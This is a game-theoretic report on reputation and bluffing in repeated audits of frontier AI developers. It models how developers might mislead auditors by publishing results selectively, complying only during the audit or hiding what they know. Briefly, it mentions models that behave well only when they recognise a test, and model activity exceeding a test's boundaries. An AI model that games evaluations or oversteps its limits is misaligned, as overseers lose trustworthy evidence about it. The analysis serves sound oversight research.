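# Reputation and bluffing in repeated audits of AI developers

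## The audit as a repeated game in which one side knows more

In an AI audit, an outside party examines an AI developer's systems, records and working practices, then reports whether the developer meets some standard of safety. Most of the interest is in the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their auditors include nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research, commercial firms such as Accenture, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. A developer and its auditor usually deal with each other more than once. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was an early example of such an audit, and over the following year METR reviewed further Anthropic risk reports on newer models.

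When audits are repeated, the auditor can judge a developer by its record, so the developer has a reason to make that record look good. A developer with a clean record may have been careful, or it may have behaved well only while the auditor's trust was worth building, and the two records look alike from outside. Economists have studied this problem under the name "reputation" since the early 1980s, mostly in settings with firms, customers and potential competitors. In AI audits, the practical worry is that a developer could use a good record to obtain certificates it does not deserve.

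### What a frontier AI audit checks

This report uses the definition of a frontier AI audit given in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The auditor verifies specific safety and security claims made by the developer, such as how much computing power went into a training run. The auditor also evaluates the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards, such as the company's own safety policy, the law or industry best practice. Both tasks rely on "deep, secure access to non-public information", which distinguishes an audit from a test that anybody could run on the public product. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside evaluations more modestly, as additional evidence for claims about what a model can do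 and how well its safeguards work.

The risks in scope are deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge these risks by examining a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. A company may control its flagship product well but not an internal tool with wider permissions, so an accurate audit of the product alone could mislead people about the company. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) had already listed audits of training design, deployment, security and governance alongside tests of the system itself, and warned of false confidence. Practice fell well short of these proposals. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access and assessments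 were one-off.

They also grade audits by how much the auditor takes on trust. At level one, the lowest of four assurance levels, an auditor spends a few weeks or months on one system and relies on the company's written statements. Level two takes months at least and adds internal documents, interviews across several departments and information about past incidents. Level three is a multi-year engagement with access to the inner workings of every model, and level four is continuous verification that aims to catch active deception. In January 2026 they put the best existing practice at level one and judged the top two levels not yet feasible. The lower two levels can catch a company's mistakes but are much less likely to catch a company that is lying, which is the case that matters for the theory of reputation.

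### What the developer knows and the auditor does not

Developers acknowledge that they know more than their evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, like compute or training information, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic instead offers evaluators deep access, and says it aims to close the gap between their understanding of its systems and its own.

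Part of that gap concerns internal test results. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the model scored near the ceiling on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so they were no longer very informative, and the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. An outsider can compare such a survey with its own measurements of the model, but the survey's answers still come from the developer's employees.

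Training is even harder for auditors to observe. According to Apollo Research, developers have far more context on their own training runs than third parties can feasibly build up. Apollo sells outside expertise, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the insiders' advantage. Brundage and colleagues note that a company can also run a large model internally without announcing it, and that auditors might not know by default that it exists. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests miss problems earlier in development, as well as the company's procedures. Anthropic has since begun to admit "embedded" evaluators with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*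 (2026) says that, unlike ordinary external evaluators, they can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about those models and talk to staff. It adds that no standards yet exist for what information embedded evaluators should get.

It is less clear that the developer knows more about incidents. A developer usually learns of internal failures first, but OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which a model's activity went beyond the boundaries of the test. Auditors also keep secrets, such as test questions they withhold to protect the integrity of their tests (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025, *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*).

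However many documents a developer hands over, it still knows more than the auditor about what it will do when meeting the standard would hurt its business. An auditor can read a safety policy and interview the people who wrote it, but has to infer whether the company would stick to the policy with a rival about to release a better model. The main evidence is what the company did before.

### Types, beliefs and the weight of the future

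In game theory, a developer's type is whatever it knows about itself or its model that the auditor does not. Each round of the game is one certification decision, such as for a model release or a yearly audit. The simplest version has two types. A committed developer meets the safety standard in every round, whatever its incentives, while a strategic developer meets it only when doing so is in its interest. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in their survey *Reputations in Repeated Games*, remark that this distinction is less sharp than it looks, because a committed player can be redescribed as one whose preferences make the committed action best in every circumstance. A developer could therefore be committed without being unusually virtuous, for example because its board would dismiss any manager who cut corners on safety.

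The auditor does not know which type of developer it faces. The developer's reputation is the probability the auditor assigns, given the record so far, to the developer being committed. When new evidence arrives, the auditor should update this probability by Bayes' rule, dividing the probability that the developer is committed and would have produced this evidence by the total probability of the evidence across all types.

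Suppose the auditor starts at 0.3 and believes that a strategic developer would meet the standard in a given round half the time. The round ends and the developer has met it. A committed developer would have done so for certain, so the new reputation is

0.3 × 1 / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.3 / 0.65 ≈ 0.46.

On the same assumption, a second good round raises reputation to about 0.63, a third to 0.77 and a fourth to 0.87. A breach at any point reduces it to zero, because a committed developer never breaches. The size of each step depends on what the auditor expects of the strategic type. If strategic developers always breached, reputation would jump to 1 after one good round. If they always complied, the auditor would learn nothing from a good round and reputation would stay at 0.3, but this would matter little to the auditor because the standard would be met every time.

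The more a developer cares about later rounds, the more it cares about its reputation. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight a player puts on the next round relative to this one. At 0.9, a certificate in the next round is worth 0.9 of one today, and a certificate in the round after is worth 0.81. An endless run of certificates worth 1 each, starting today, adds up to 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. A patient player has a discount factor close to 1, while a company that expects to run out of money soon has a low one.

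An equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs in which no player gains by changing strategy, and beliefs follow from the record by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. It does not apply to events that have zero probability under the strategies, because it would require dividing by zero. Other outcomes are hard to sustain among players who understand the game, because some player would do better by changing strategy.

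### A numerical example

A single numerical example can illustrate most of the theory. In each round, the developer decides whether to meet the standard, and the auditor certifies or refuses without seeing that decision. At the end of the round, the auditor learns for certain what the developer did. The payoffs to a strategic developer and the auditor are as follows.

| | Auditor certifies | Auditor refuses |
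|---|---|---|
| Developer meets the standard | Developer 1, auditor +1 | Developer 0, auditor 0 |
| Developer does not meet it | Developer 2, auditor −4 | Developer 0, auditor 0 |

The auditor starts with a probability of 0.3 that the developer is committed. The figures are invented, but their order is realistic. A certificate is worth having, skipping the safety work saves time and money, and certifying an unsafe developer harms the auditor (or the people it acts for) more than certifying a safe one helps, in this example four times as much.

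The structure closely follows the standard teaching example in Mailath and Samuelson, where a firm chooses high or low effort and each customer decides whether to order a customised product, which is worth buying only if the firm makes the effort. The auditor here needs more confidence than their customer, who must think high effort at least as likely as low. Unlike this model, *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), which analyses audits of whether a company has removed particular data from a trained model, assumes that the auditor knows the trained model's relevant characteristics, for example from a public register. That is a reasonable simplification where the law requires disclosure, but it rules out a misleading reputation because the auditor already knows the developer's type.

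Suppose the two play a single round, and let p be the probability that the developer meets the standard. The auditor's expected payoff from certifying is p × 1 − (1 − p) × 4, or 5p − 4, and its payoff from refusing is 0. The auditor therefore certifies only if p is at least 0.8, and is indifferent at exactly 0.8. This threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain; if the loss were 9 instead of 4, it would be 0.9.

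In a one-round game, a strategic developer has no later rounds to consider. It gets 2 from breaching and 1 from complying if the auditor certifies it, and nothing either way if the auditor refuses. It therefore breaches if there is any chance of a certificate. Only the committed type then meets the standard, so p is 0.3, and the auditor refuses because it would lose 2.5 on average by certifying. The same reasoning rules out any equilibrium in which the auditor certifies even some of the time.

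This is a poor result for everyone. The committed developer did the work but gets no certificate. The strategic developer gets 0, but if the auditor could believe that it would comply, it could comply and earn 1, and the auditor would also gain 1.

### What the example leaves out

Real auditors do not always answer yes or no. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. This verdict does not clearly belong in any one column of the table.

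There are also more than two players. Anthropic works with METR, SecureBio and Accenture and is talking to others, so a developer may have several reputations at once, and Brundage and colleagues worry about companies shopping for a favourable auditor. Competitors affect the cost of compliance, since a careful developer can lose business to a careless one that makes the same safety claims for less money. The example also assumes that the public sees whatever the auditor sees. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying that it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. In the public version of its own August report, Anthropic said that AI had "not yet" sped up its research by a factor of 2, but the private version called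 it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2, as Brinsa recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Some models do include more players. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) has regulators, developers, users and commentators, and the commentators earn a reputation of their own when their advice about a system's safety proves right.

The example assumes that the auditor always finds out about a breach once the round is over and that it only wants to certify correctly. These two assumptions affect the result more than any of the omissions above, and later sections relax both.

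### Does repetition help the auditor or the developer?

If everyone knows that the developer is strategic and the game never ends, the auditor could announce that it will certify until the first breach and never again. Always complying is then worth 1 / (1 − δ) to the developer, where δ is its discount factor, and breaching at once is worth 2, so the developer is willing to comply whenever δ is at least one half. But it is also an equilibrium for the auditor always to refuse certification and the developer always to breach, and nothing in this version of the game favours one equilibrium over the other. A good record also doesn't change anyone's beliefs about what kind of developer this is. Mailath and Samuelson make the same complaint about the firm in their model. However often the firm has made the effort, the standard theory gives customers no reason to think effort is more likely now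 than at the start.

The 0.3 chance of a committed developer provides that reason. Good conduct can now raise the auditor's belief that the developer is committed, so a strategic developer has something to gain from it. This may benefit the auditor too, since a developer that meets the standard only to look good has still met it, and each certificate in that period is worth +1. The danger comes in the round when the developer decides it will gain more by exploiting its reputation than by keeping it. Ignoring discounting, four deserved certificates make up for one undeserved one, so whether the auditor comes out ahead depends on how long the good conduct lasts and how quickly the auditor stops certifying once it ends.

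## What counts as a bluff, and when hiding what one knows pays

A bluff is conduct that a strategic developer, or a developer with an unsafe model, chooses so that the auditor will take the developer for a committed one or the model for a safe one. Conduct is not a bluff if the developer would have acted the same way had the auditor been unable to learn anything from it. A strategic developer that meets the standard in order to look committed is therefore bluffing, even though it is doing what the auditor wants.

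In a bluff about conduct, the developer meets the standard for now, so the certificate is accurate even though the auditor is wrong about the developer. In the numerical example, the developer loses 1 per round by meeting the standard, and the auditor gains 1. In a bluff about the model, the developer passes audits with a model that does not meet the standard, and the auditor loses 4 on every certificate from the first round on.

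The two kinds of bluff exploit different gaps in the auditor's knowledge. *Merging, Reputation, and Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Sorin 1999) distinguishes games in which a player is unsure about payoffs from games in which it is unsure about its opponent's strategy, and uses "reputation" for uncertainty about strategy. The auditor can be bluffed about conduct because it does not know whether the developer would still comply under pressure, and about the model because it does not know whether the certificate it is about to issue is worth +1 or −4.

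### Lies, omissions and honest mistakes

If developers can claim to be committed to safety with no downside, both committed and strategic ones will do so, and an auditor who starts with a 0.3 probability that a developer is committed will stay at 0.3. Meeting the standard changes the auditor's belief because strategic developers give something up to meet it, and so meet it less often than committed ones. A lie with no downside therefore achieves little against an auditor who thinks it through. But if a regulator can fine the company for a false statement, or an embedded evaluator can check the statement the next day, the developer's willingness to make it is some evidence.

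A developer that complies only when somebody is watching is bluffing about conduct if it complies because it wants the auditor to think that it would do so unwatched. If it complies because a breach would bring a fine larger than the saving, it is responding to deterrence, and would comply even if the auditor knew exactly what kind of company it was. The same is true of the developer in the previous section, which complied because one breach would end its certificates for good. Everyone knew that it was strategic, so nobody had a mistaken belief about it.

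Hiring security staff for the week of the audit and letting them go afterwards has more in common with a bluff about the model. The certificate covers the whole year, so the company has not met the standard, and the auditor gains nothing from one week of good security. Selling a product that behaves well only when it recognises a test is also closer to such a bluff, provided the developer knows that it does this.

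A developer that publishes only its good results may say nothing false. Suppose a safe model passes each test with probability 0.9, and an unsafe one with probability 0.5. The developer runs ten tests, the model fails five, and the developer publishes only the five passes. An auditor who thinks there were only five tests multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 for each pass, or by about 19 in all. Its belief that the model is safe rises from 0.3 to 0.89, which is enough for a certificate in the numerical example. If it had known about all ten tests, the failures would have lowered that belief to about 0.003.

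The harm here comes from the auditor misunderstanding how the developer chose what to publish. An auditor who knows which tests the developer ran can treat every missing result as a failure, which gives a developer with good results a reason to publish them all. Selective publication is a bluff if it is meant to make an unsafe model look safe, but developers leave things out for other reasons too. When Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's assessment of its research speed, METR had already seen it, so the redaction could mislead the public but not the auditor.

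The third case is a developer misled by its own model. It tests the model in good faith, finds nothing wrong and tells the auditor so, but the model is unsafe. The auditor issues a certificate it will regret, just as it would after a successful bluff. But this is an honest error, because the developer did not know there was anything to hide. Threatening to punish bluffs would not have prevented it, though better tests might have.

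### Does the developer know its own model?

The theory assumes that the developer knows its own type, so it does not easily account for honest error. The assumption is reasonable for the developer's future conduct but more doubtful for its model. A developer has more evidence than the auditor, but it still has to interpret that evidence. For instance, Anthropic's own autonomy tests gave it little information about Claude Opus 4.6, and outside partners identified some of OpenAI's incidents.

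One repair is to let the developer's type be its evidence about the model, and not the truth about the model. Suppose half of all new models are unsafe, and the developer's own tests find the fault in 60% of unsafe models and never raise a false alarm. After clean internal tests, the probability that the model is safe is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.71.

An auditor who requires a probability of at least 0.8 that the model is safe should refuse to certify this developer, even if the auditor is certain that the developer is sincere. If the internal tests caught 80% of unsafe models, the probability would be 0.83 and the auditor should certify. The auditor therefore needs to know how well the developer's tests detect unsafe models, as well as whether the developer is bluffing.

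This repair also exposes a bad incentive to avoid revealing tests. A developer that never runs such a test cannot give away the result, and it can truthfully say that it knows of no problem. If it skips the test for that reason and lets the auditor assume the test was run, I would count that as a bluff, because the developer knows it wasn't. If the developer says that it skipped the test, it isn't bluffing, and the auditor can decide what to infer.

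### A theory that began with disarmament talks

Work for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency produced the standard answer to how much a player can gain from knowing something its opponent doesn't when the two meet repeatedly. In the mid-1960s the agency was working with Mathematica, a Princeton consulting firm whose game theorists included Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns. In Hart's *An interview with Robert Aumann* (2006), Aumann recalls that he and Maschler noticed that the Geneva negotiations with the Soviet Union were repeated and that neither side knew how many weapons the other held. The Soviets could therefore learn something about the American arsenal from an American proposal, which could affect what they did in later rounds.

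The informed side must either use its information for a short-run gain, at the risk of revealing it, or conceal it to gain more later, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005). Aumann summarizes this in the interview by saying that "in the long run, you cannot use information without revealing it".

The team reported its results to the agency between 1966 and 1968, but few people could get copies of the reports. Sorin saw their code numbers in another paper in 1978 and was "very frustrated" until a colleague gave him copies of three. Aumann and Maschler's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (1995) made the reports public.

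The basic model has two possible states, a and b, and only the informed player learns which is true. The two players then play the same game round after round, and each sees what the other did. The game is zero-sum, so whatever the informed player gains, the uninformed player loses. Both care about their average payoff over a very long run. Let p be the probability that the uninformed player assigns to state a. In an audit, the developer would be the informed player, the auditor would be the uninformed player, and the state would be the developer's type.

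If the informed player ignores its information and behaves the same way in both states, its actions reveal nothing and p never changes. The players are in effect playing a single game whose payoffs are the averages of those in the two states, weighted by p and 1 − p. The value of this game is u(p), so the informed player can guarantee itself u(p) on average, and the uninformed player can prevent it from getting more.

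The theorem also uses cav u, the smallest concave function that never falls below u. Its graph is like a string stretched tightly over the top of the graph of u. The string follows u where it bulges upwards and runs straight across the dips. Aumann and Maschler proved that the infinitely long game is worth cav u(p) to the informed player.

### When to hide, when to tell and when to do a bit of both

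*Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) presents three small games whose best policies are quite different. Two of them can be framed as audits.

In the first story, a developer can save money by cutting corners in one of two areas, and only the developer knows which one. Each round it cuts corners in one area and the auditor inspects one area. The developer gains 1, at the auditor's expense, if it cuts corners in the area that saves money while the auditor inspects the other. Otherwise neither gains anything. Suppose p is 1/2. In a single round the developer should cut corners in the profitable area, which succeeds half the time and so earns it 1/2 on average. But the auditor then knows where to look in every later round, and the developer earns nothing more.

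The developer can do better by cutting corners in each area half the time, regardless of where the savings are. The auditor then learns nothing, and the developer earns 1/4 on average in every round. Half of its corner-cutting serves only to hide the other half. With a discount factor of δ, hiding is worth (1/4) / (1 − δ) in total, so it beats the one-off gain of 1/2 whenever δ is above one half. (If there were a known last round, the developer would stop hiding when it arrived.) For any p, the averaged game is worth u(p) = p(1 − p). This function is concave, so cav u equals u, and the developer gains nothing in the long run by revealing information. Choosing at random is an old way to hide information. According to Sorin's *Bluff and Reputation*, it creates uncertainty about a player's next move or about its private information.

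In the second story, one of the developer's two safety systems is faulty, and again only the developer knows which. Each round, the developer relies on one system and the auditor inspects one. The developer loses 1 to the auditor when it relies on the faulty system and the auditor inspects that system. If the developer hides its knowledge by using each system half the time, it loses 1/4 per round on average when p is 1/2. If it always relies on the sound system, the auditor soon works out which one is faulty but cannot use this knowledge, and the developer loses nothing. Here u(p) = −p(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and negative in between. The string lies flat at zero, so cav u(p) is 0 for every p, and the developer does best by fully revealing what it knows.

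Renault's remaining game is more abstract. The informed player chooses Top or Bottom, the uninformed player chooses a column, and the informed player receives the following payoffs.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a, Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| State a, Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| State b, Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| State b, Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

With p = 1/2 again, the informed player gets 0 whether it reveals the state or hides it completely. If it reveals the state, its opponent plays Middle in state a and Left in state b, and loses nothing. If it hides the state, its opponent plays Right in every round, where gains of 2 and losses of 2 cancel out.

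It can get 1 by giving away part of the secret. In state a, it picks Top with probability 3/4 and Bottom with probability 1/4; in state b, it picks Top with probability 1/4 and Bottom with probability 3/4. It then plays the same row for ever. When the opponent sees Top, its probability for state a rises to

(1/2 × 3/4) / (1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 3/4,

and it stays there, because later rounds add no new information. At 3/4, Left costs the opponent 3 per round on average, Middle costs 1 and Right costs 1, so it can't avoid paying at least 1. The state is probably a, which makes Middle tempting, but there is still one chance in four that Middle will cost 4. The same calculation applies in reverse if the opponent sees Bottom.

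In this game, the graph of u has two peaks of height 1, at p = 1/4 and p = 3/4, and falls to 0 at p = 0, 1/2 and 1. The graph of cav u is flat between the peaks, so cav u(1/2) = 1.

### Why the long game is worth cav u(p)

The method in the last example works in general. By choosing its first action at random, with probabilities that depend on the state, the informed player can split its opponent's belief p into any set of new beliefs whose average is p. To produce the belief q with probability λ, it sends the corresponding signal with probability λq/p in state a and λ(1 − q)/(1 − p) in state b. With λ = 1/2, q = 3/4 and p = 1/2, these are the probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 used above. After the split, the informed player ignores its information and earns u at the new belief. The best average it can get is the height of the string at p, so it can guarantee cav u(p).

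It is harder to show that the informed player cannot do better. To earn more than u at the current belief, it must act differently in the two states, which moves the belief. Renault shows that the extra gain in a round is at most the expected movement of the belief in that round, multiplied by the largest payoff in the game. The belief must eventually settle, because it is a probability between 0 and 1 and its expected value in the next round equals its current value. Once it has nearly settled, the informed player is hardly using its information.

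With two states and M as the largest payoff, ignoring signs, this argument puts a limit on the average payoff over T rounds:

cav u(p) + 2M√(p(1 − p)) / √T.

In the corner-cutting story with p = 1/2, the limit is 1/4 + 1/√T. After 100 rounds it is 0.35, still well above the long-run value of 0.25. For 16 rounds or fewer it is at least 1/2, which the developer could earn in a single round anyway, so the formula isn't useful there. No AI developer has been through 16 yearly audits, so for audits I trust the reasoning behind the theorem more than its exact value.

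Another gap between this proof and practice is that the uninformed player must know its opponent's strategy to work out what an action reveals, and an auditor doesn't know the developer's strategy. Aumann and Maschler used a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell to make the uninformed player, in Sorin's words, "immune against any bluffing strategy" without knowing the opponent's strategy. The auditor keeps two running averages, one of what the developer would have earned so far in state a and one for state b. It then chooses its actions to keep both averages from staying above fixed ceilings. In the corner-cutting story with p = 1/2, both ceilings are 1/4.

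### What carries over to audits

If the auditor reads the evidence correctly, a reputation cannot rise on average. Suppose a developer bluffs about a model that has a 0.3 chance of being safe, and the auditor certifies it only if the auditor's belief that it is safe reaches 0.8. Since that belief must average 0.3, the chance that it ever reaches 0.8 is at most 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. In those cases the model is unsafe at most one time in five, so certified unsafe models make up at most 0.2 × 0.375 = 0.075 of all cases. Unsafe models make up 0.7 of all cases, so at most 0.075 / 0.7, or about 11%, of them are ever certified, regardless of the number of audits or the developer's strategy.

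This limit holds only if the model stays the same and the auditor knows how often unsafe models produce good records. The developer that hid five failed tests got its certificate by breaking the second condition. The limit also doesn't apply to bluffs about conduct. A strategic developer deserves its certificates as long as it reliably meets the standard, whether its reputation is 0.3 or 0.8.

Auditors also see less than the players in these games, who observe every move. Aumann and Maschler extended their theorem to players who receive only signals about each other's actions. As Sorin points out, the informed player can then use information without revealing it, by acting differently in the two states while the signals look alike. The long game is still worth cav u(p), but with u recalculated to include these undetected differences in action, which can only help the informed player. A developer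 can therefore exploit whatever the audit fails to detect without revealing what it knows.

How far ahead the auditor looks may also matter. Waizmann (2022), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players*, replaces the uninformed player with a series of players who each play only once. The theorem still holds if these players see past actions perfectly, but if they don't, the informed player can sometimes get strictly more than it would against a single long-lived opponent. An auditor that thinks only about its current contract is much like these short-lived players.

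If the auditor also has secrets, such as test questions it has held back, the theory is less definite. Renault describes a game in which both sides have private information and one player can guarantee itself at most −1/4, while its opponent can only guarantee to hold it to 0. Because these guarantees differ, the infinitely long game has no single value. Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) found that a game can lack a single value even when only one side is informed, if the players care about something other than their long-run average payoff.

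The zero-sum assumption fits audits worst. In the numerical example, both sides gain when a developer that meets the standard gets a certificate. A developer with a safe model wants the auditor to know it, but must show it in a way that a developer with an unsafe model wouldn't copy. For games of this sort, Aumann, Maschler and Stearns proposed what Renault calls a joint plan. The informed player sends a message about the state, and both players then follow an agreed course of action that depends on the message. The plan holds only if the informed player can't gain by sending a different message, and neither player can gain by breaking the agreement and taking the punishment. In the numerical example, a bare claim to meet the standard fails the first condition, because a developer that breaches gets 2 with a certificate and 0 without one. Some joint plan always exists in the games Renault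 describes, but it need not be a good one. Sorin notes that cooperation can be impossible in equilibrium even when both players would benefit from it, because of missing information, lack of trust and the chance to cheat.

For a bluff about conduct, a more natural assumption is that the secret affects only the developer's payoffs, as in Pęski (2008), *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side*. The auditor cares whether the developer meets the standard, but not how much this costs the developer. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei 2020) analyses such a game between a patient seller and a series of buyers. Only the seller knows how much high quality costs to provide, and every type of seller is tempted to cheat. Sellers with higher costs can profit from the buyers' uncertainty, but only by cheating while the buyers trust them, which reveals something about their costs each time. In the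 equilibria that Pei constructs, they can then rebuild their reputation through good conduct and cheat again.

The gain from this is modest. Suppose the numerical example has no committed type, but the developer might be one for which meeting the standard costs only 0.2 per round instead of 1. Pei's result then implies that a very patient developer with the higher cost can average at most about 1.17 per round. It would get at most 1 if the auditor knew its costs, and 2 if it could breach in every round and still be certified. Pei adds that the uninformed player's patience does not affect the zero-sum result, but can matter once the two sides share some interests.

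## Bluffing when the number of audits is limited

Suppose the developer and the auditor both know from the start that there will be exactly 20 audits. Under the standard theory, if the auditor is certain that the developer is strategic, the auditor never certifies it, even though one might expect a strategic developer to behave well for most of the audits and cheat near the end.

### Selten's chain-store paradox

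The economist Reinhard Selten reached this result in 1978 with a story about a chain store that has branches in several towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If one does, the store can either share the market or start a price war. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, give the store 0 for sharing, −1 for a price war and more than 1 if the rival stays away. The rival gains by opening if the store shares the market and loses if the store fights. It seems sensible for the store to fight the first few rivals to frighten off the rest.

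Selten's argument starts in the last town. The store has no later rivals to deter, so it shares the market, and the last rival, knowing this, opens. In the second-last town, a price war would cost the store 1 and change nothing in the last town, so the store shares there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town. Milgrom and Roberts (1981), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out the odd implication that even if the store had somehow fought every rival so far, the next one would still expect it to share the market.

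The same reasoning applies to a series of 20 audits. The last audit is effectively a one-round game, so a developer known to be strategic gets no certificate. Complying in audit 19 can't change that, so the auditor refuses a certificate in audit 19 too, and so on back to the first. Both sides get 0 in every round. The argument holds even if they don't know exactly how many audits there will be, as long as they know an upper limit.

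Milgrom and Roberts trace the paradox to the assumption that everybody knows the store's payoffs, knows that everybody else knows them, and so on. A small doubt is enough to resolve the paradox. Kreps and Wilson suppose that the store might, with some small probability, enjoy price wars. Milgrom and Roberts suppose that it might be following a simple rule, such as always fighting. Either way, an ordinary store can fight early rivals so that later ones believe it is aggressive. In one of Kreps and Wilson's examples, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the store is aggressive keeps every rival out until about the last ten towns.

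Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with observing that a store's bluff can work even if every rival knows the store is ordinary, as long as each rival is unsure that the others know. A developer with several auditors might therefore keep up an act that none of them believes, because each auditor thinks the others might believe it.

### Working backwards through 20 audits

In the numerical example, the doubt comes from the 0.3 chance that the developer is committed. We assume that every breach comes to light after the round (a later section drops this assumption) and that the developer cares equally about all 20 rounds. A breach then proves that the developer is strategic, so Selten's argument applies from that point on and the developer gets no more certificates.

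With one round left, a strategic developer breaches. The auditor certifies only if the developer's reputation is at least 0.8, as in the one-round game.

With two rounds left, a strategic developer whose reputation is already above 0.8 complies now and breaches in the last round, which earns it 1 + 2 = 3 instead of 2. If its reputation r is below 0.8, a clean round has to raise it to 0.8, or the auditor will refuse in the last round. By Bayes' rule, the reputation after a clean round is r divided by the total probability that the developer complies, so that probability must be r / 0.8. The auditor certifies now only if the probability of compliance is at least 0.8, so r must be at least 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

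Applying the same step again gives a threshold of 0.512 with three rounds left and 0.8ⁿ with n rounds left. The threshold is about 0.328 with five rounds left and 0.262 with six, so a reputation of 0.3 is enough for a certificate when six or more rounds are left.

For the first 14 of the 20 rounds, a strategic developer complies for certain, because a reputation of 0.3 will still earn it a certificate in the next round. With six rounds left, it will need a reputation of 0.328 in the next round. For compliance to raise its reputation that far, the total probability of compliance must be 0.3 / 0.328 ≈ 0.916. The committed type accounts for 0.3 of this, so the strategic type must comply with probability (0.916 − 0.3) / 0.7 ≈ 0.88. The same calculation applies to the remaining rounds, as long as the developer's record stays clean.

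| Rounds left | Reputation before the round | Probability that a strategic developer complies | Probability that the auditor certifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 7 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 1/2 |

The last column applies while the auditor has not yet refused. After its first refusal, the auditor refuses in every later round, so the overall chance of a certificate halves in each of the last five rounds.

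In the first row of the table, fourteen consecutive clean audits leave the developer's reputation unchanged, because both types would have passed them all. Earlier in the report, four good rounds raised reputation from 0.3 to 0.87, but that calculation assumed that a strategic developer would comply only half the time. An auditor who still assumes this while the developer is building a record will trust the developer far too much.

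### Why neither side can be predictable

With six rounds left, a strategic developer must randomize between complying and breaching in equilibrium. If it were certain to comply, a clean round would leave its reputation at 0.3, which is too low for any further certificate, so it would do better to breach now. If it were certain to breach, a clean round would prove that the developer was committed, and the auditor would certify it in all five remaining rounds. A strategic developer could then comply once, be mistaken for a committed one, and earn 1 + 4 + 2 = 7 instead of 2.

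The auditor has to randomise for a similar reason. If it were sure to certify with five rounds left, the developer would strictly prefer to comply with six left, and its reputation would never rise to the level that justifies the certificate. If the auditor were sure to refuse, the developer would breach. When the auditor certifies half the time, the developer gets 1 now from complying and expects another 1 next round (half of 2), which equals the 2 it would get from breaching. The auditor is willing to randomise because, at a compliance probability of 0.8, its expected payoff is 0 whether it certifies or refuses.

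A real auditor is unlikely to toss a coin to decide whether to issue a certificate. It could get the same effect by issuing a narrower certificate that is worth half as much to the developer, such as one that permits only a limited release. Randomness in the developer's behaviour is more plausible. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, each firm's payoffs differ slightly in ways that only it knows. No firm randomises, but its choice looks random to outsiders because they don't know exactly what it stands to gain.

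The equilibrium also depends on how the auditor reacts to a breach in the first 14 rounds. Neither type breaches then, so the event has zero probability and Bayes' rule doesn't apply. Kreps and Wilson assume that any lapse convinces everyone that the player is weak. If the auditor instead left its beliefs unchanged, as if either type might have made a mistake, the developer's reputation would still be 0.3 after the breach. The developer would then lose nothing by breaching and have no reason to comply. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, calls such unchanged beliefs "passive conjectures".

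If the discount factor is at least one half, discounting leaves the thresholds unchanged and affects only the probability that the auditor certifies when it randomizes. With a discount factor of 0.9, that probability is 0.56 in the last five rounds. With a discount factor below one half, a strategic developer breaches as soon as it has a certificate, so the auditor needs a reputation of at least 0.8 from the start.

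### Who gains from the bluff

A strategic developer earns 1 in each of the first 14 rounds and a total of 2 over the rest of the game, which makes 16. It would earn nothing if the auditor knew its type. This is a bluff about conduct, so the auditor gains too. The auditor earns a total of 14 over the first 14 rounds, about 0.58 in the next round, and nothing on average after that.

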